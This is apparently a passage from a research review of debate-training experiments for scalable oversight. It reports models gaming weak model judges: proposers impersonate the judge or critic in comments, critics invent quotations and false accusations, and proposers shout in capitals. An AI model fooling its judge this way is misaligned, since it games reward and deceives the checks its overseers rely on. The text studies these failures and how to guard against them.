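The proposer learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the training and in nearly all of them after 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

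The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which shows how well its verdicts separate right solutions from wrong ones:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of them and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, its coefficient is 0.64. If the proposer learns to make the judge accept 69 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, the average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.93, but the coefficient falls to 0.33.

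Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, skill learned from the known answers carried over to other problems much less well than before, but skill at convincing the judge carried over almost as well as before. The researchers suggest that a debater can exploit an error in the judge on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Best-of-N sampling could not have revealed this difference.

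Two attempts to solve the problem without a critic failed. In one, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, but the proposer learned to fool the judge even faster. In the other, the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The DeepMind team argues that this kind of hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether the gap between judge and model matters more than the quality of the judge, or less. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics against a range of fixed judges, without critics. With one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57% to 91% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. One accepted solution gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

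In Wang's experiment, the models fooled poor judges more thoroughly than good ones. If the gap in ability between judge and model determined when hacking began, it should have started later when the judge was further ahead of the model. In the two comparisons Wang chose in advance, it started sooner. But only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own quality. The result is therefore weak evidence about strong models with much weaker judges.

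### How much debate improved the answers

With a critic, the accuracy of the judge's verdicts stayed roughly constant for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The table shows the highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Training method | Peak accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
| Known answers | 77.3% | 1 |

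Debate therefore recovered 2.1 points (74.7 − 72.6) of the 4.7-point gap (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%. The upper baseline of 77.3% comes from a single run. If its true value were 75.9%, the lower end of the 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 65%.

The DeepMind researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the peak for the judge alone. They concede that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The four debate runs used different word limits and, in one case, different instructions for the critic. Their results were still similar, which makes it less likely that one lucky setting produced the gain.

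The two-point difference at the peak probably understates the practical benefit. Stopping training at the peak requires knowing the right answers, which a developer who needs a judge doesn't have. Training would probably continue past the peak, where the proposer with no critic gets worse. However, learning is slower with debate, because the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep training stable and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

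They also matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Critics seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and proposers after about 40%. There was no clear sign that the two were cycling through strategies, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues outline would need evidence of this kind.

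### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words per critique, with a penalty for exceeding it. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's post. The researchers now think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

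The critic has two advantages. It sees the solution before it writes, so it can adapt its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. It also gets no reward for admitting that a solution is right. At debate's peak, about three in four solutions were right, so a critic that always attacked was usually attacking a right answer.

The critic's instructions did not remove this incentive. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions and criticize only errors that mattered, and others to make the strongest case against the solution, but after training both behaved the same way. They often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. They pointed out steps the proposer really had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. When given 150 words, they became more aggressive and used more bold type, although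 the proposer's accuracy held up.

A word limit also restricts honest critics. An error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and the judge may miss it if the critic has to leave out the explanation. The experiment used competition problems with a single final answer, so it gives little idea of how serious this restriction would be for longer work.

In the study by Wells and colleagues, the proposer improved despite hacking by the critic. This doesn't necessarily mean that such hacking does little harm, because the two experiments differed in several ways that could affect the outcome.

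| | Wells and colleagues | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer and critic | Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Weak judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Mostly within the model's ability at the start | Many still unsolved at the start |
| Longest critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Judge's verdicts during debate training | Much less accurate in the longer debates | About equally accurate for much longer |
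| Proposer's accuracy | Rose throughout | Rose, then levelled off |

The critic spoke last in both teams' main debates, so that alone can't explain why only one judge stayed accurate. The word limit is a likely reason, but the DeepMind judge was also more capable. It is also unclear why accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's runs without a limit but not in Wells and colleagues' run. Carro and colleagues conclude from the training studies that debate is promising but that protecting the judge remains an open problem.

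### When rebuttals helped

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little in their tests with untrained debaters, but said rebuttals might still be useful in training. The DeepMind experiment supports this, though only for a weak judge.

With the standard judge, the researchers saw no advantage in letting the proposer rebut the critic. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. The weakened judge performed best with a rebuttal, less well with only a critique and worst with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to solutions almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

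This fits most of Arcadia Alignment's results. Its judge also gave short verdicts without reasoning, and rebuttals helped on two of its three tasks.

The debates did not become more honest. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. In its rebuttals, the proposer wrote in capital letters and made accusations. But the judge focused more on the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one. The first solutions, which are the only part a developer would keep, also improved.

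A rebuttal also lets the proposer speak last, which may matter as much as what the proposer says. In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, the critic answered the rebuttal, and the judge became much less accurate. Neither team tested whether the benefit comes from answering the critique or from speaking last. Having both sides write their final statements at the same time could test this.

### Fixed and trained critics

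Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting stronger critiques, which suggested that an untrained critic might be enough. The DeepMind researchers instead infer that the critic has to train together with the proposer, because preliminary runs with a fixed critic produced results no better than with the judge alone.

Both results could be correct. A fixed critic may catch most of the errors in 10 or 20 solutions sampled from an untrained model. But over many rounds of training, the proposer could learn which errors that critic misses, just as it learned to exploit the fixed judge. A critic that is also trained could adapt as the proposer's errors change.

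However, the DeepMind team describes the runs with fixed critics only briefly and gives no figures for them. Those critics were also separate models, while the trained critic shared its weights with the proposer. Practice at finding errors may have made the shared model better at solving problems, a benefit that would not depend on competition. A clearer test would give the same proposer either a fixed copy of its starting model or a critic that trains separately, with the same word limit. The existing experiments do not settle whether debate needs two players that improve together.

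### Did the truth keep its advantage?

Khan and colleagues' tournament suggested that persuasive skill helps debaters more when they defend right answers. Arnesen and colleagues' 2024 experiment is consistent with this, because the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. In both studies, the stronger debaters also quoted more of the story.

The advantage was small, and Radhakrishnan had found no strong effect. In that study, when one debater was more skilled, the judge's accuracy depended heavily on whether that debater was defending the right answer. Both studies used stories hidden from the judge, with verified quotations, so they can't show whether the advantage would remain without a trusted text.

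The DeepMind experiment tested this more directly, using mathematics. The researchers gave a critic solutions from a fixed model and used the known answers to train the critic in two ways. When the critic was rewarded for correctly labelling each solution as right or wrong, it learned to do this reasonably well. When it was rewarded only if the judge reached the correct verdict, it improved slowly. So the critic could learn to tell whether a solution was right, but had difficulty convincing the judge.

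The researchers don't know why. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick with its first answer. The task is also harder than it sounds because the judge rules on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a flawed argument can still reach the right number. Finding an error therefore doesn't always show that the answer is wrong, and someone may have to solve the problem again to check.

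Training overcame instructions to mislead for the proposer, but not for a critic facing the weakened judge. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, its accuracy started very low, and one early response included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Its accuracy then recovered to nearly the same peak as before, presumably because solving the problem was the easiest way to win. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training because the weakened judge kept believing them. The researchers call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to override than a goal the model has acquired in training.

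In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on QuALITY questions using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator protocol, in which honest play should win if certain assumptions hold. Instead, the models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's equilibria and what training can reach. But their models had only about a billion parameters, and they updated the prover at most 20 times, so weak models or too little training could also explain the failure.

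### An inaccurate judge can still teach

In the training experiments, the judge's accuracy was an unreliable guide to the accuracy of the answers.

In the DeepMind study, when the proposer trained without a critic, its accuracy and the judge's fell together. In Wells and colleagues' study, the judge became much worse while the solutions improved. The deceptive critic in the DeepMind study also made the weakened judge less accurate, but the solutions improved about as much as they did with an ordinary critic. With a rebuttal, training with the weakened judge led to almost the same final proposer accuracy as training with the standard judge, although the weakened judge was less accurate throughout.

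The DeepMind researchers tentatively suggest, from a few runs, that how quickly the judge gets worse during training may matter more than how accurate it is at the start. Most debate experiments measure the judge's accuracy only once, before training, so they miss any such decline.

### Training without human judges

No human judged the debates in any of the 2026 training runs. The DeepMind team considers this realistic. It expects AI companies to use current models to judge the next generation, because a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens, which is too much for people to assess. The team's post gives people the job of writing the debate rules, auditing the results and revising the rules.

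That makes the experiments a fairly direct test of one plausible way to use debate, but weak evidence about how people would judge. A person might dismiss a critique that demands a verdict in capital letters, yet believe a calm false claim that a model would catch. In the COVID-19 experiments, GPT-4o and people often disagreed about the same debate. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained on human verdicts comes closest to a human judge, but those verdicts were on other debaters, none of them trained to win.

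Experiments on mathematics also don't test for a problem that Carro and colleagues found with moral dilemmas, where models chose answers to suit the judge's apparent opinions. The judge has no opinion to flatter on a competition problem, and an automatic check can reveal when the proposer has fooled the judge. The DeepMind researchers expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder for a model judge to resist on questions without a clear right answer. For those tasks, they suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful model and training with a smaller model and judge.
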